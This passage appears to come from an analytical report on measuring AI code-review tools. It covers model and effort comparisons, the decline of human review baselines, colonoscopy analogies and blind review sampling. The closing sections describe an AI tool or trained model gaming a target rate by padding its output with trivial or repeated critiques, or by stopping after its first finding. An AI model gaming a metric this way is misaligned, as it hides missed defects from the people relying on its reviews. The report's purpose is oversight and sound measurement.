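| Haiku, low | 12 (22%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 27 (49%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 19 (35%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 22 (40%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 28 (51%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Opus, low | 18 (33%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
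| Opus, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 30 (55%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |

For a team using Haiku, the smallest model, at low effort, raising the effort is better than switching to Opus at low effort. Raising the effort catches 15 more wrong patches for about half a cent per review, while switching catches six more for about four cents.

A team using Opus at medium effort would gain little from high effort, which caught only one more wrong patch, for an extra $2.30. Adding a second model looks more promising, because Haiku at high effort rejected five wrong patches that Opus at medium effort had accepted. Together they rejected 34 of the 55 wrong patches (62%) for about 10 cents per review, catching more than Opus at high effort and costing less. But the pair might also reject up to six of the 35 correct patches, compared with two for Opus alone. A model from another company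 might add more, since the three tested here may miss the same defects.

Before paying for either option, a team should check whether the tool accepts patches even when its comments describe a defect. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect in their comments. A lower threshold for rejection could block some of these patches, but it would probably also block more correct ones.

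If the logs show a sudden increase in reviews with no recorded reasoning, the provider may have reduced the model's effort. At low effort, Opus did no recorded reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it accepted the patch in all 18.

The study's main weakness is its definition of a wrong patch. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI model judged that the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those patches, high effort no longer clearly beats low for any of the models. The study also covers a single public project, and Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory. Shen develops a tool that uses this kind of review. A team should therefore repeat the comparison on its own known defects. The study's 810 main reviews cost only about $33.

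### How the human baseline decays

All these steps depend on knowing what human reviewers would have found, and that knowledge goes out of date as people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Between early 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

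If the human finding rate fell in proportion to written comments, a baseline of 8% would drop to 4.3% with no change in the code. A team that kept updating its baseline would then accept a tool that finds defects about half as often as people used to.

A decline in human review is easy to miss if a team tracks only whether reviews took place. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects. For pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that people reviewed stayed near 80%, but by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests with signs of AI use, they had fallen to 36%. Some of the drop may be due to the volume of code, since the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much as before.

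The remaining human reviews also turn up different kinds of defects. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described leaving low-level problems to AI and concentrating on higher-level concerns. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 9% of respondents described using AI to support their reviews, in some cases by running it before the human review to catch common problems. Someone who reviews a change after AI has caught those problems will find fewer defects, even if they are just as careful as before.

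People who read the tool's comments first no longer review the code independently of it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports an experiment with 29 developers in which those who started from an AI review kept 89% of the issues it raised and looked mostly at the lines it flagged.

It's less clear whether people also lose the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain the drop.

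*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss among 13 Norwegian doctors. The researchers counted growths of at least 5 mm before the doctors used AI and again after it was removed. The experienced doctors' detection rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors seemed to improve from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

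### Keeping some work under blind human review

A team can keep its baseline current by choosing one change in 20 at random and having a person review it without seeing the tool's comments. The tool reviews the same change separately, and someone compares the two lists of defects before the change goes live. The reviewer should not see any earlier version that the author corrected with the tool's help.

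For the team in the running example, this means 10 changes a week, or about five hours of work. After a year, the team will have 520 blind reviews. If 42 of them contain a confirmed finding, the current human rate is 8.1%, with an interval from 6.0% to 10.7%. The team can also check directly how many of the 42 findings the tool made too.

This is too slow to detect a sudden failure, because a quarter produces only about 10 findings. It may also overstate what people find in ordinary reviews. Rex (2023), in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, cites a study that filmed doctors first without their knowledge and then with it, and concludes that they know how to examine patients well but may not do so unless they are watched.

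### Why the expected rate must not become a target

Suppose the tool reports defects in 4% of changes, the expected rate is 8%, and the vendor adjusts the tool until the two rates match. The easiest way to do this is to make the tool report a badly named variable in another 4% of changes. The chart returns to normal, but the tool misses as many serious defects as before.

AI training can produce this kind of padding without anyone intending it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points that people had made. The model learned to produce far too many critiques, and its performance on benchmarks got worse. When the reward also penalised irrelevant points, the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques.

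A tool can also stop too early. If the target is the share of changes with at least one finding, finding a second defect in the same change doesn't bring the tool closer to it. If the defect rate doubles, a tool tuned to report defects in 8% of changes can stay at 8% while its recall halves.

People usually reply that a team can prevent this by confirming every finding and giving serious ones more weight. Colonoscopy provides some evidence, because medical bodies have set targets for doctors' finding rates since 2002. The main measure is the share of a doctor's patients in whom a pathologist has confirmed at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. It has remained useful despite being a target. In one large study, each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination.

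Rex knows of only one clear case of doctors who found one growth and stopped looking. Those doctors didn't know anyone was measuring their detection rate, and they probably stopped because US insurers generally pay only for the first growth removed. But doctors have professional and legal reasons to be thorough. A model trained to reach a number may not have learned anything comparable.

Confirmation removes false and duplicate findings but not trivial ones, because an engineer will confirm that a badly named variable is badly named. In colonoscopy, unconfirmed counts of all growths reward doctors for removing harmless ones. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI assistance increased the removal of one largely harmless type by 39%.

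Severity weighting removes the credit for trivial findings, but it has its own problems. Jain, Javier and colleagues (2026), in *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, explain that advanced growths are uncommon, so a rate based on them varies a lot by chance and depends heavily on which patients a doctor sees. Serious software defects are rare too, and in the running example even a chart designed for rare events took about a year on average to show that recall had halved. Someone also has to decide what counts as serious, and a vendor with a target to meet would prefer a broad definition.

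Neither remedy makes a tool keep looking after its first finding, but counting every serious defect in a change helps. Jain and colleagues cite a comparison in which academic and community clinics differed by 10% on the share of patients with an adenoma, but by 25% on a measure that also included the number of adenomas.

A tool adjusted to match the expected rate will match it even if its recall is poor, so the team should keep that rate out of the tool's instructions, its training rewards and the vendor's contract. If the vendor needs a target, the team can use recall on known defects that the vendor hasn't seen, and replace those defects regularly.
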